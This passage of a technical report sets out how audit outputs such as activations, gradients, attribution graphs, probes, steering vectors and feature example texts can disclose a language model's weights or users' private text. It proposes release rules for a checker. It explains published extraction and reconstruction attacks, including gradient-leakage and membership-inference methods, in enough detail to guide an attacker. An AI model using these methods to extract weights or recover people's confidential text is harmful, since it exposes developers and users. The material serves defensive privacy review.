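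Averaging also doesn't hide text that every conversation shares. If 200 conversations begin with the same system message, they all have the same activations within that message, so averaging across conversations leaves those activations unchanged.

### Rounding and noise

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced Vec2Text and rounded the embeddings to 8 bits per entry. They measured recovery with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for matching word sequences. Rounding lowered the score from 59 to 19 on one dataset, while the embeddings remained just as useful for search, but only from 36 to 27 on another. Their inverter was trained on unrounded embeddings, and an attacker who knew about the rounding could train a better one.

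Rounding would probably give less protection against SIPIT. Nikolaou and colleagues guarantee recovery if the error in each vector is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Suppose these are 2 units apart and a checker rounds 4,096 entries to the nearest 0.1. The typical error is about 1.85 units, which is above the limit of 1 for guaranteed recovery. But the error points in an almost random direction, so only about 0.03 units of it lie along the line between the two candidates. A recipient who picks the nearest candidate would still almost always be right.

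The evidence on whether noise prevents text recovery is mixed. Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to embeddings, which cut Vec2Text's BLEU score to 13% of its original value and made search only 2% worse. Seputis and colleagues found a similar pattern. Dong and colleagues had less success protecting activations. Noise that only mildly reduced a model's accuracy left their trained inverter as effective as before, and noise in the model's input vectors stopped the inverter only when the model was answering at random. Their weight-based attack, however, failed even with the least noise they added to the activations.

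Dong and colleagues needed the model to be able to finish its answer from the noisy activations. An auditor who wants to publish an average may be able to accept much more noise, so the trade-off could be better in an audit. Someone would have to test this on the particular output, using an inverter trained on noisy vectors.

### Releasing only part of a vector

An auditor can also release a projection, which reduces each vector to a few numbers, such as the coordinates in a two-dimensional plot or a single probe score. These numbers carry less information than the full vector but may still include the sensitive part. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that store a conversation in a fixed-size block of numbers, each of which mixes information from many tokens. They could predict private facts about users from a small, noisy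 selection of those numbers.

A probe score for every token may be enough to recover the words. A recipient with the weights and the probe could follow SIPIT's procedure, matching scores instead of vectors. A 16-bit score has up to 65,536 possible values, more than the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Many tokens would have similar scores, but grammar and context would rule out many wrong candidates. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it is a reason to be cautious about exact scores for each token. A single 16-bit score for a whole message cannot identify a long text unless the recipient already has a short list of possibilities.

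### Proposed rules for vectors and averages

The proposed rule treats a single vector as a copy of all the text the model had processed up to that token. A recipient may have the vector only if they may also have the text, and the limits that protect the weights still apply. The same rule covers a full set of logits. It allows an auditor to receive the 200 vectors from their own test prompts, as long as no confidential system message came before the prompts. Vectors from a customer's conversation may go only to people who are allowed to read that conversation. The choice of layer, rounding or added noise should not change the decision unless someone has tried to recover the text from vectors with the same protection.

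For averages, the proposed rule requires at least ten independent people, the usual statistical threshold, and weights each person equally. The auditor would average over each person's tokens first, then over people. In a plain average over all tokens, if 199 people wrote 20 tokens each and one wrote 5,000, that one person would get 56% of the weight. No experiment shows that ten people are enough, so the number is only a starting point.

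Any text that all the contributors share must be safe to release on its own. The checker must also compare each average with earlier ones to guard against differencing. If a message's presence alone is confidential, as it could be for a helpline, the average should not be released unless tests show that a recipient with a list of likely messages cannot tell which ones it includes.

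## Attribution maps and gradients

Auditors often calculate attribution maps, such as the shaded plot in the hypothetical audit, from gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, each showing how fast a result changes with one number. Three kinds of output have similar names but can reveal different secrets:

- An input gradient measures how a result, such as a probe score, changes with the numbers that represent the input. Many attribution maps start from one.
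- A weight gradient measures how the model's error on a text changes with each weight. Developers use weight gradients to train models, and an auditor might use them to trace an answer back to training documents.
- An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that contributed to an answer and how strongly they affected one another.

### How an input gradient can reveal weights

The tiny model described earlier computes *y* = 2*a* − *b*, so raising *a* by 1 raises *y* by 2, and raising *b* by 1 lowers *y* by 1. Its input gradient is therefore (2, −1) for every input, and these are the two secret weights. Any linear model *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* likewise has *w* as its input gradient, so a single map discloses the whole model.

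Some maps multiply each slope by the input's value to show how much that input contributed. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the map is (6, −4). Anyone who knows the input can divide by 3 and 4 to get the weights, 2 and −1, and anyone who knows the weights can divide by them to get the input. The same file can therefore disclose the model to one recipient and a customer's data to another.

The second kind of attack has worked on commercial services. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions. In one study, attackers reconstructed people's private data from explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services.

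Language models contain many linear steps, although they are not linear overall. One of these steps computes the logits, *z* = *W h*, so the gradient of a token's logit with respect to the final activation *h* is that token's row of *W*. If *h* has *d* = 4,096 dimensions, one such gradient discloses 4,096 weights. A recipient with only activations and logits would need 4,096 token positions to work out the same row. The proposed rule is to treat any gradient across a single linear step of the model as a copy of that step's weights. The gradient of a linear probe's score with respect to its input activation is less of a problem, because it reveals only the probe's coefficients.

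Gradients recorded on both sides of a linear step can supply equations for its matrix, as pairs of activations do. If an auditor released 409 pairs of each, the combined pairs could determine about 19% of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The proposed limit of 409 positions should therefore apply to the total of activation and gradient pairs.

### Networks with ReLU units

Most gradients pass through nonlinear steps, which make the weights harder to recover. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied a network with one layer of *h* ReLU units:

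*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ max(*A*ᵢ · *x*, 0)

Here *A*ᵢ is the list of weights that unit *i* applies to the input, and *w*ᵢ multiplies the unit's output. The unit is off when *A*ᵢ · *x* is negative. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is linear and its gradient stays the same. When one unit switches, the gradient changes by *w*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, which exposes that unit's weights except for their sign.

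Suppose the network computes 3 max(*a*, 0) + 2 max(*b*, 0). At *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the gradient is (3, 2). At *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, it is (0, 2). The difference, (3, 0), comes entirely from the first unit.

Milli and colleagues' algorithm picks a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find each point on it where the gradient changes. It then works out the signs from the network's outputs. The number of queries grows roughly as *h* log *h*, regardless of the number of inputs. Without gradients, the number an attacker needs grows at least as fast as *h* times the number of inputs.

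The proof assumes that the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, so there can't be more units than inputs. The small network in each layer of a language model usually has several times as many units as inputs, so the proof does not cover even one layer.

Milli and colleagues also trained copies of image classifiers to match the originals' gradients. For a small network that recognised handwritten digits, 10 gradient queries were enough to train a copy to 95% accuracy, while training on predictions alone took 1,000. For two larger networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries needed only about tenfold.

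These results are a warning about gradients in general, but they do not show that anyone can copy a large language model this way. Oksuz and colleagues found few attacks on explanations of text or language models in work up to August 2026. A large model's size also makes it harder to copy. An input gradient for a 500-token message has about two million numbers, so it would take at least 3,900 gradients to match the number of weights in a model with eight billion. Together, those files would be as large as the model, so a limit on total output size would prevent anyone from exporting that many.

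### Membership in the training data

Input gradients can also help with membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, used the tendency of models to be more certain about records they were trained on. Small changes to such a record barely affect the prediction, so the entries of its gradient are small and vary little. The attacker classifies a record as a member if the variance of its gradient entries is below a threshold.

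The attack worked on shopping and hospital records with hundreds or thousands of yes-or-no entries. It was ineffective on images, and no better than guessing on two datasets with few entries per record. The vulnerable models had overfitted. For example, the shopping model was right on 100% of its training records but only 75% of new ones.

The model's error on a record was enough for the attack, and Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that the gradient added anything. An auditor with access to logits can calculate that error for any text, so may learn nothing new about membership from a map. A reader who has only the published map might still learn something about membership.

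Processing the gradient may protect one kind of information but not another. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients from many slightly altered copies of an input. When Shokri and colleagues used SmoothGrad maps to infer whether an input was in the training data, their attack did no better than guessing. But Milli and colleagues found the maps almost as useful as raw gradients for copying a model.

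Oksuz and colleagues describe a later attack that also overcame the protection for training data. It altered the parts of an image that a map marked as most or least important and measured how the model's confidence fell. The attack worked with seven kinds of map, including SmoothGrad. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it identified 2.2–3.7% of the training images. A version without maps also beat older attacks, so the maps explain only part of the improvement.

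Another type of explanation lists the training records that most influenced an answer. If it shows the records themselves, it discloses training data without any attack. By repeatedly requesting such explanations, Shokri and colleagues reconstructed nearly all of some training sets. A checker should therefore review a list of influential documents the same way as the documents themselves.

### How weight gradients reveal text

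For a linear step *y* = *W x*, the weight gradient from one token is *g x*ᵀ, where *g* is the gradient of the error with respect to *y*. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of *x*. If *x* = (1, 3) and *g* = (2, 5), for example, the rows are (2, 6) and (5, 15). A recipient can work out *x* up to a scaling factor, so the weight gradient reveals almost as much about the text as the activation does.

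With several tokens, the matrices add, and each row becomes a combination of the tokens' vectors. If there are fewer tokens than *d*, these combinations occupy only part of the space, like a plane in three dimensions. The vector of a token that was not in the text will almost never lie in that part. Someone with the model's weights can therefore test every token in the vocabulary to find which ones were in the text, then use a later layer to put them in order.

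The first attacks used trial and error. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) started with random inputs and adjusted them until their weight gradient matched that of the secret inputs. This recovered images almost exactly, and most of the wording of three sentences given to BERT, a small language model. *DAGER* (2024) introduced the test for individual tokens and recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly from models including Llama 2.

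More recent attacks work on larger models and on gradients averaged over many texts. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reconstructed film reviews from gradients averaged over 16 of them in GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights. The reconstructions scored 76 out of 100 for matching word sequences, compared with 32 for *DAGER*'s method. *SOMP* still recovered meaningful text from averages over 128 reviews. Sixteen reviewers would meet the minimum of ten proposed for averages of activations, so that minimum does not protect averages of weight gradients.

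*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rounding and noise prevent the recovery of text from gradients. The tests used short texts and Gemma-3-4B, and assumed that the attacker knew the weights and the length of each text. Storing the gradients at 16 bits per number instead of 32 lowered the share of matching tokens only from 99% to 95%. Noise too weak to harm the model's training lowered the share to 71% for one text and 19% for a batch of eight. Kalikman and colleagues expect their method to fail as the number of tokens approaches *d*. In a model with *d* = 4,096, 128 reviews averaging more than 32 tokens exceed that number. But a large number of tokens is not a reliable safeguard against other methods.

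An auditor who fine-tunes a model may want to export the changes to its weights, which come from weight gradients. Li and Li recovered text from such changes even after several training steps. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains only a small set of added weights. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) points out that recovery is harder with LoRA because more texts are consistent with its gradients. In one set of tests, however, *MineGrad* (2026) recovered 93–100% of the tokens in short texts from the LoRA gradients of small models.

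Weight gradients and fine-tuning updates should be classed as unsafe, no matter how many texts were used to compute them. Only recipients who are allowed to read all of those texts may have them. Like activations, weight gradients from secret test prompts could reveal the prompts to the developer. To report that a training document influenced an answer, the auditor can usually release one rounded score instead of the gradients.

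### What an attribution graph contains

Researchers make attribution graphs by a method called circuit tracing. They replace the small network in each layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates its calculations using features. They then hold the attention pattern fixed for one prompt, so that each feature's effect on later features becomes a simple multiplication. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the effect of feature *s* on feature *t* as

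effect = *a*ₛ × (*e*ₜ · *J* *u*ₛ)

where *a*ₛ measures how strongly feature *s* responds, *u*ₛ is the vector it adds to the activations, and *e*ₜ is the vector that detects feature *t*. The matrix *J* describes how the model carries information between them. The graph draws each feature as a node and each effect as an edge.

A saved graph can contain much more information than its picture shows. In *CodeCircuit* (2026), each file covered up to 10 possible next tokens and 8,192 features, and a separate record listed the task and whether the answer was correct. A proposed assessment of each part follows.

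| Part of the graph | What it could disclose |
|---|---|
| Input nodes | The prompt, word for word |
| Layer numbers | A minimum for the number of layers |
| Feature responses | Approximate activations, if the recipient has the transcoder |
| Error nodes | Exact activations, if the file stores the error vectors and the recipient has the transcoder |
| Edge weights | Equations about the model's weights, if the recipient has the transcoder |
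| Example texts for features | Training data or users' text |
| Task records | The auditor's tests |

Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that adding a prompt's errors makes the replacement model behave exactly like the original on that prompt. Anyone with the transcoder, all the feature responses and the error vectors can therefore add them up to get the original network's outputs. A graph that stores error vectors should count as a file of activations.

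Edge weights are harder to judge. If the developer has published the transcoder, the recipient knows *e*ₜ and *u*ₛ, so each edge gives one equation for the entries of *J*, which depend on the attention weights. A graph with 8,192 features could have 33.5 million edges, twice the number of entries in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The equations may be impossible to solve because they mix several layers and attention heads, but no experiment has settled this. The proposed class for a full graph is therefore "unsafe".

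Researchers usually prune weak nodes and edges to make a graph readable, which also makes it safer to release. A graph with 100 nodes has at most 4,950 edges. If the auditor reports each edge as a whole percentage between −100 and 100, the edges hold fewer than 40,000 bits in total, compared with about 65,000 for the probe in the hypothetical audit. It would be reasonable to rate such a graph safe for the weights if the auditor removes feature responses and error vectors. The limit of 100 nodes is only a convention. Pruning does not protect the prompt, so the recipient must still have permission to read it.

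### Choosing a form for an attribution map

An auditor can report the same attribution map in several forms. The table shows the most information each form could hold for a 500-token message, not counting the message itself. It also shows a proposed class for the weights and the text.

| Form | Maximum information | Weights | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient for every token | 33 million bits | Unsafe | Unsafe |
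| Exact score for every token | 8,000 bits | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Heat map with eight shades | 1,500 bits | Safe, with conditions | Unsafe |
| Ranked list of the top ten tokens | 90 bits | Safe | Unsafe |
| Written summary of 300 characters | 2,400 bits | Safe | Unsafe, but easy to check |

A full gradient can contain rows of weights. It can also depend on all the text up to the point where the model produced the result, whereas an activation depends only on the text up to its own token. The checker should therefore treat even one token's gradient as a copy of all the text up to the result.

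Exact scores are far smaller, but someone with the matching activations can derive exact equations from thousands of them. That many scores may also be enough to identify the words. A checker could still release a few scores after reviewing how the auditor calculated them.

The heat map can be released without risk to the weights only if the checker's own software calculates it from ordinary text and draws the image. Otherwise, a dishonest auditor could replace the activations with chosen vectors so that each shade revealed part of a weight, or hide data in the image file. Blacking out the words hides the customer's message from most readers, but someone with the model's weights could test a guess at the message by calculating its map and comparing the shades.

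A ranked list of ten words reveals little about the model, but it might include the customer's name. Listing only the words' positions would be safer but less useful.

A written summary can contain more information than a heat map because its author can write anything, but a checker can read it and remove names or quotations. For the public, the auditor could replace the heat map with a sentence such as "The deception score rose most on promises of a refund," which reports the finding without showing the customer's message.

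## Probe weights and steering vectors

The probe in the hypothetical audit is a list of 4,097 coefficients. Ritchie rates regression coefficients as safe, but that rating often doesn't hold for the texts used to fit a probe, because auditors use far fewer examples than a regression would need.

### How auditors fit a probe

The auditor starts with texts that have known answers. Suppose that in 500 of them the model deceives a user and in another 500 it is honest. The auditor records one activation *h*ᵢ for each text, usually at the last token, and gives it a label *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for deceptive and −1 for honest. A ridge probe has the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

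Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *w* · *h*ᵢ − *b*)² + λ |*w*|²

The first part adds up the squared errors. The second part penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A logistic probe works the same way but measures errors with probabilities.

The simplest probe needs no minimising. The auditor averages the deceptive activations to get *m*₁, averages the honest ones to get *m*₀, and subtracts:

*w* = *m*₁ − *m*₀

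This difference of means is also a common steering vector. Adding it to the model's activations pushes the model towards deception, and subtracting it pushes the model towards honesty.

### More coefficients than texts

Checkers usually require a regression to have at least ten residual degrees of freedom. This probe has 1,000 − 4,097 = −3,097. Without a penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would give all 1,000 texts exactly the right score.

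A probe that fits its training texts exactly reveals which texts the auditor used. Each of them scores exactly 1 or −1, which a new text will almost never do, so anyone who can run the model can calculate the score of a customer's message and find out whether the auditor used it. In a wage regression, an exact fit can expose the wages themselves, but a probe has yes-or-no labels in place of wages, and these are rarely secret.

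A penalty removes the exact match but may leave a weaker pattern. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, tried membership inference on a ridge regression of income data and did little better than guessing. Such data normally cover far more people than the regression has coefficients, so the result may not apply to probes. Linear classifiers trained on the fixed outputs of a larger network are more similar to probes, and *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) found that membership inference works less well on them when there are more examples per class. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) approximately reconstructed training images from small nonlinear classifiers trained on such outputs.

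One proposal is to fit fewer coefficients by using public texts to choose 50 directions, then using the confidential texts only to decide how much of each direction to include. The file would still contain 4,097 numbers, but only 51 could vary freely, which leaves 949 residual degrees of freedom. The auditor would have to measure how much accuracy the probe loses.

### Difference of means as an aggregate

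Each entry of *m*₁ − *m*₀ is the difference between two averages. Ritchie classes averages as linear aggregations, which he rates unsafe. This report proposes applying the threshold, dominance and differencing rules to the people whose texts went into the two averages. If the texts are training data, the checker would count independent sources instead of people. *Genesis Steering* (2026), for example, builds steering vectors from a model's own fine-tuning examples.

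Each average needs its own minimum of ten people. A vector built from 500 honest texts and one deceptive text is just the deceptive text's activation minus an average that a recipient may be able to estimate. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) built vectors like this by subtracting a model's average activation without a password from its average activation with a particular secret PIN. In the largest effect, adding one of these vectors to a model that had no PIN raised detection of the PIN by 80 percentage points, but the average effect over all PINs, layers and strengths was about zero.

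One text can dominate the average when its activation vector is much longer than the rest or when the method weights texts unequally. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to texts on which the model strongly favours one concept over its opposite. An auditor can limit dominance by clipping, which means shortening long vectors before averaging them.

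### Subtracting one probe from another

Suppose an auditor releases a difference-of-means probe, then removes a mislabelled text and releases a corrected version. In a simple case, each activation has two entries, the honest average is (1, 1), and the three deceptive texts have activations (4, 2), (6, 4) and (2, 9).

| | Deceptive average | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| All three texts | (4, 5) | (3, 4) |
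| Without the third text | (5, 3) | (4, 2) |

A recipient who has both probes can multiply the first by 3, multiply the second by 2 and subtract:

3 × (3, 4) − 2 × (4, 2) = (1, 8)

This is the third text's activation minus the honest average. Adding back the honest average, (1, 1), gives the activation, (2, 9), which should have the same protection as the text. If the first version uses *n* texts, the recipient multiplies it by *n* and the second version by *n* − 1 before subtracting. The recipient also needs the honest average, but anyone who can run the model on similar texts can estimate it.

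Rounding gives some protection because the recipient multiplies the rounding errors too. With 500 deceptive texts and weights rounded to the nearest 0.001, the typical error in each recovered entry is about 0.2. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studied a layer of Llama-3.1-8B in which entries typically varied by only about 0.1 between texts of the same class. But over all 4,096 entries, two texts would typically be about 9 units apart, while the error along the line between them would still be about 0.2. A recipient with a list of likely texts could therefore pick out the right one. In Gemma-3-12B, entries varied by more than 60, so the same rounding would hide almost nothing. A rounding rule therefore has to depend on how much the entries vary in the model being inspected.

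Trained probes have the same weakness. Ritchie writes that regression coefficients cannot "be differenced because of the interdependencies", but Bertran and colleagues did exactly that. For a ridge regression fitted with and without one record *x*, they showed that

*C* (*w*₊ − *w*₋) = α *x*

where *w*₊ and *w*₋ are the weights with and without the record, α is a single number, and the matrix *C* depends on how the inputs vary together and on the penalty. The attacker estimates *C* from public data of the same kind. They can find α if the regression has a constant, because the constant's input is always 1. The attack recovered deleted records almost perfectly from linear regressions. It also worked on classifiers that used 4,096 fixed features of small images, about as many inputs as a probe has.

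To attack a probe, the attacker would need to estimate *C* by running the model on similar texts. The estimate would also be rougher if the auditor had used fewer texts than the activation has entries. These obstacles may protect a probe from the public, but they are a poor reason to approve two nearly identical versions. Under the proposed rule, the texts used to build any two released probes for the same layer should either be the same or differ by the texts of at least ten people.

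### Noise and direct attacks

In *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment*, Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) protect steering vectors with clipping and noise. For each pair of good and bad answers to the same prompt, they subtract one activation from the other and clip the difference to a length of at most 1. They then average the clipped differences and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every entry. This provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one example can change the likelihood of any result.

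The noise is small compared with a whole vector's effect but large compared with one example's. Someone who subtracted a vector built from 499 examples from one built from 500, to recover the extra example, would get an error of about 14 in every entry, while the example's total length would be at most 1. In most of the tests, steering worked about as well with noisy vectors as without noise. Noise might affect a probe more, so the auditor should measure the probe's accuracy again after adding it.

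Few researchers have attacked probes or steering vectors directly. Goel and colleagues describe theirs as the first membership inference attack on steering. It used the steered model's answers rather than the vector itself. They planted a pair of invented words in the examples, then prompted the steered model with one word and counted how often the other appeared in 100 answers. For Llama-2-7B, the attack gave a false alarm 4% of the time and missed a planted pair 1.8% of the time. Clipping and noise raised these rates to 10% and 19%. Invented words are easier to trace than ordinary messages, so these results may overstate the risk to a customer. No published attack appears to have recovered a text from the weights of a single language-model probe.

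### A proposed dominance measure for trained probes

A difference of means is easy to check, but it often detects a property less accurately than a trained probe does. Sadeghi and Becker measured how often a probe gives a higher score to a random text with a property than to one without it. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the difference of means did this 60–89% of the time, compared with 96–98% for the best probes that also adjusted for variation within each class. Auditors will therefore want to release trained probes as well.

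The weights of a ridge probe are a weighted sum of the training activations:

*w* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *h*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ = (*y*ᵢ − *w* · *h*ᵢ − *b*) / λ

This holds because the penalty balances the errors at the minimum. The texts the probe fits worst have the largest *a*ᵢ. A logistic probe with the same penalty has a similar formula, in which *a*ᵢ depends on the probability the probe assigns to the wrong answer.

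A checker could measure how much each text contributes to the sum. The proposed measure is

*s*ᵢ = |*a*ᵢ| |*h*ᵢ| / Σⱼ |*a*ⱼ| |*h*ⱼ|

where |*h*ᵢ| is the length of the activation after subtracting the average of all the training activations. Without this subtraction, anything that all the texts share would make their lengths look more alike than they are. The checker would add up the shares of all the texts from one person and refuse the probe if anyone had more than 10%. Ten equal contributors would have 10% each, so this limit matches the usual threshold, but no experiment supports it.

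In a small example without the constant or the subtraction, ten deceptive texts have the activation (1, 0), ten honest texts have (−1, 0), and one unusual deceptive text has (0, 3). With λ = 1, the ridge probe is (0.95, 0.30). The unusual text has a 24% share, and each of the others has about 4%. Both classes have at least ten texts, so a ten-text minimum per class would not have revealed the problem on its own.

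The result changes if the unusual activation is (0, 12):

| Unusual activation | Share in the ridge probe | Share in the difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 24% | 12.5% |
| (0, 12) | 8% | 36% |

A longer activation makes up a larger share of the difference of means. Its share of the ridge probe falls as it gets longer, because a very small weight is enough to give a long activation the right score.

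At 8%, the unusual text passes, but the probe's second weight still comes from that text alone. A reader who knew the penalty and that every other text had a zero in that position could work out that the missing entry was either 12 or 1/12. Like a (1, *k*) rule, the measure therefore protects a text from outsiders but not from someone who knows the other contributions. This gap matters more in a real probe because, when there are fewer texts than activation entries, almost every text has some part of its activation that no other text shares. A low share should therefore count as protection only against recipients who do not know most of the other texts.

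Some evidence supports looking at unusual texts first. In tests on image classifiers, *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that the images most vulnerable to membership inference were mainly unusual ones near the border between classes.

### What a probe reveals about the model

A probe reveals the hidden size and one direction in the activations of one layer. Its weights are a combination of activations, so it would be reasonable to count the probe as one position towards the proposed limit of 409.

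The direction is not much use without the model. A recipient needs an activation to calculate a probe score, and has to change the model's activations to steer it. The numbers also mean nothing in another model, because each model arranges its activations differently, and entry 17 in one has no particular connection with entry 17 in another.

Research on translating between models makes this protection less certain. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, which translates text embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one without needing any texts that both models have processed. It trains networks to make the translated vectors resemble real ones from the known model, preserve the distances between them, and recover the originals when translating back. In the best case, the translated embeddings let the team extract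 some information from 80% of a sample of 50 emails.

But vec2vec needs a large collection of vectors. With 10,000 vectors from the unknown model, it matched only 1% of texts to the right embedding among 8,192, compared with 81% for 50,000 vectors and 92% for a million. A probe is a single vector, and the limit of 409 positions would stop an auditor from exporting anything close to 50,000. Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on embedding models, so it may work less well on a language model's activations.

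Other methods can translate a single probe or steering vector, but they need more access to both models:

- Sadeghi and Becker fitted a translation to the activations of both models on 12,800 shared texts. Translated probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Translated steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect.
- *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) aligned the output matrices of two models, which have a row for each token, and used the result to translate steering vectors. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) used the same method for a probe, with 100,000 sampled tokens. Logits alone would not give a thief what this method needs, because they reveal the output matrix only up to an unknown transformation.
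- *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) translated vectors that change the language of a model's answers. They worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

A large set of named vectors could provide the missing access. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated vectors for thousands of words, each pointing in the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They used 6,000 of these vectors to fit a rotation between two language models, then used the rotation to translate vectors for other words. It preserved 92% as much of the steering pattern as the best linear translation did. Fewer than 600 names were enough for a partial translation between language models and image classifiers, where translated vectors had about a fifth of the effect of the receiving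 model's own vectors.

An auditor who published 600 steering vectors with labels such as "deception" and "flattery" might therefore give competitors a rough dictionary for the model's activations. Nobody seems to have tried this with ordinary steering vectors. Counting every released probe and steering vector towards the limit of 409 positions would rule out a set that large, but the limit was chosen to protect weight matrices and may not be the right one for translation.

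### What can leave instead of the weights

Most readers want to know whether a probe works, and an auditor can report that without releasing the probe's coefficients. The table lists some proposed replacements for the coefficients and the conditions for releasing each one.

| Output | What a reader can learn from it | Proposed condition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, false alarms and missed cases | How often the probe is right | Whole percentages, with at least ten people behind each rate |
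| Scores on agreed public texts | How the probe treats particular cases | One version of the probe, with rounded scores |
| Layer, list of texts and penalty | How to fit the probe again with access to the model | Public texts, and a layer number that the developer agrees to release |
| Results on texts chosen by a regulator | Whether the probe works outside the auditor's own tests | The developer runs the probe and the auditor can check the results |
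| Probe translated into an open model | Roughly what the probe detects | The same checks on the texts as for the original probe |

Rounding protects error rates from differencing. Suppose a probe is right on 950 of 1,000 messages, and on 949 of 999 after the auditor drops one. The exact figures reveal that the probe was right on the dropped message, but both accuracy rates round to 95%, which hides this.

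Scores need more care, because each one gives an equation for the probe's weights. A recipient who also has the activations needs 4,097 independent scores to solve for any linear probe. About 1,000 are enough for a ridge probe fitted to 1,000 texts that the recipient knows, because its weights are a sum of those texts' activations. Keeping to one version also matters. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) describes attacks that reconstruct a deleted example using only queries to a model before and after the deletion.

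The translated probe is the most speculative replacement. The auditor would fit the translation on the developer's servers and export only the translated probe, so its dimension would match the open model's hidden size instead of the developer's secret one. Others could then study the probe on a model they can run, but its accuracy there would not show how well the original probe works.

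## Extracted features and their example texts

An auditor who trains a probe must first choose the property it will detect. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor can extract thousands or millions of directions, called features, and work out afterwards what each one responds to. A feature usually comes with a label, statistics and example texts, and each of these can disclose something different.

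### How a sparse autoencoder works

The auditor runs a large collection of texts through the model and records an activation vector *h* for each token, usually at one layer. The autoencoder's encoder then calculates how strongly each feature *i* responds to the vector:

*a*ᵢ = max(*e*ᵢ · *h* + *c*ᵢ, 0)

A feature fires on a token when *a*ᵢ is above zero. The decoder has a direction *u*ᵢ for each feature and adds these directions up to rebuild the vector:

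*ĥ* = *b* + Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *u*ᵢ

The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ Σᵢ *a*ᵢ |*u*ᵢ|

The squared error penalises a poor copy, and the sum favours copies with a low total feature strength, which usually means few features. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two rebuild the activation with strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. The third rebuilds it alone with a strength of 5, so its penalty is lower.

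In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and their reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

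The table is a proposed classification of what an auditor might export for one feature.

| Output | Closest familiar output | What it could disclose | Proposed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder vector | Probe | Hidden size, training texts | Same checks as a probe |
| Dictionary direction | Steering vector | Hidden size, training texts | Same checks as a steering vector |
| Firing rate | Frequency | Presence of a rare text | Minimum number of people |
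| Label | Written summary | Any secret it mentions | A person reads it |
| Top texts | Maximum | The texts themselves | Unsafe unless the texts are public |

### Top texts and lists of features

Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with excerpts from the 20 texts on which it fires most strongly. If the texts are customers' messages, the excerpts contain the customers' exact words.

The top texts are also extreme values, which Ritchie rates as unsafe. He recommends that automatic checkers block maxima and minima unless a researcher asks for an exception. Safe Researcher Training warns that ranks, like maxima, disclose something about a whole group. If a feature responds to threats of self-harm, its top text exposes the customer who wrote about self-harm most explicitly.

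Paraphrasing the text may not protect that customer, because an unusual story can identify its author however it is worded. Ritchie similarly doubts that rounding or noise can protect a maximum, because a value extreme enough to be informative will still be informative after a little blurring.

An auditor might export only a list of the features that fired on a text, without the text itself, but the list could still reveal private information. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) tested how well an attacker could reconstruct inputs from activations in which most entries were zero. The positions of the nonzero entries accounted for most of the leakage, including people's identities, while their values added little. A list of features also gives positions without values, although the activations in the study did not come from a sparse autoencoder. Labels make such a list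 easier to read. For example, "redundancy", "depression" and "unpaid rent" would summarise a customer's message without quoting it. The proposed rule is to protect a list of features for one text in the same way as the text.

### Firing rates and labels

A firing rate is the share of tokens, or of texts, on which a feature fires. Ritchie treats percentages as equivalent to counts because readers can usually find the total. If an auditor tested 10 million tokens, a published rate of 0.00001% means the feature fired on exactly one token. Firing rates therefore need a minimum count, as other frequencies do.

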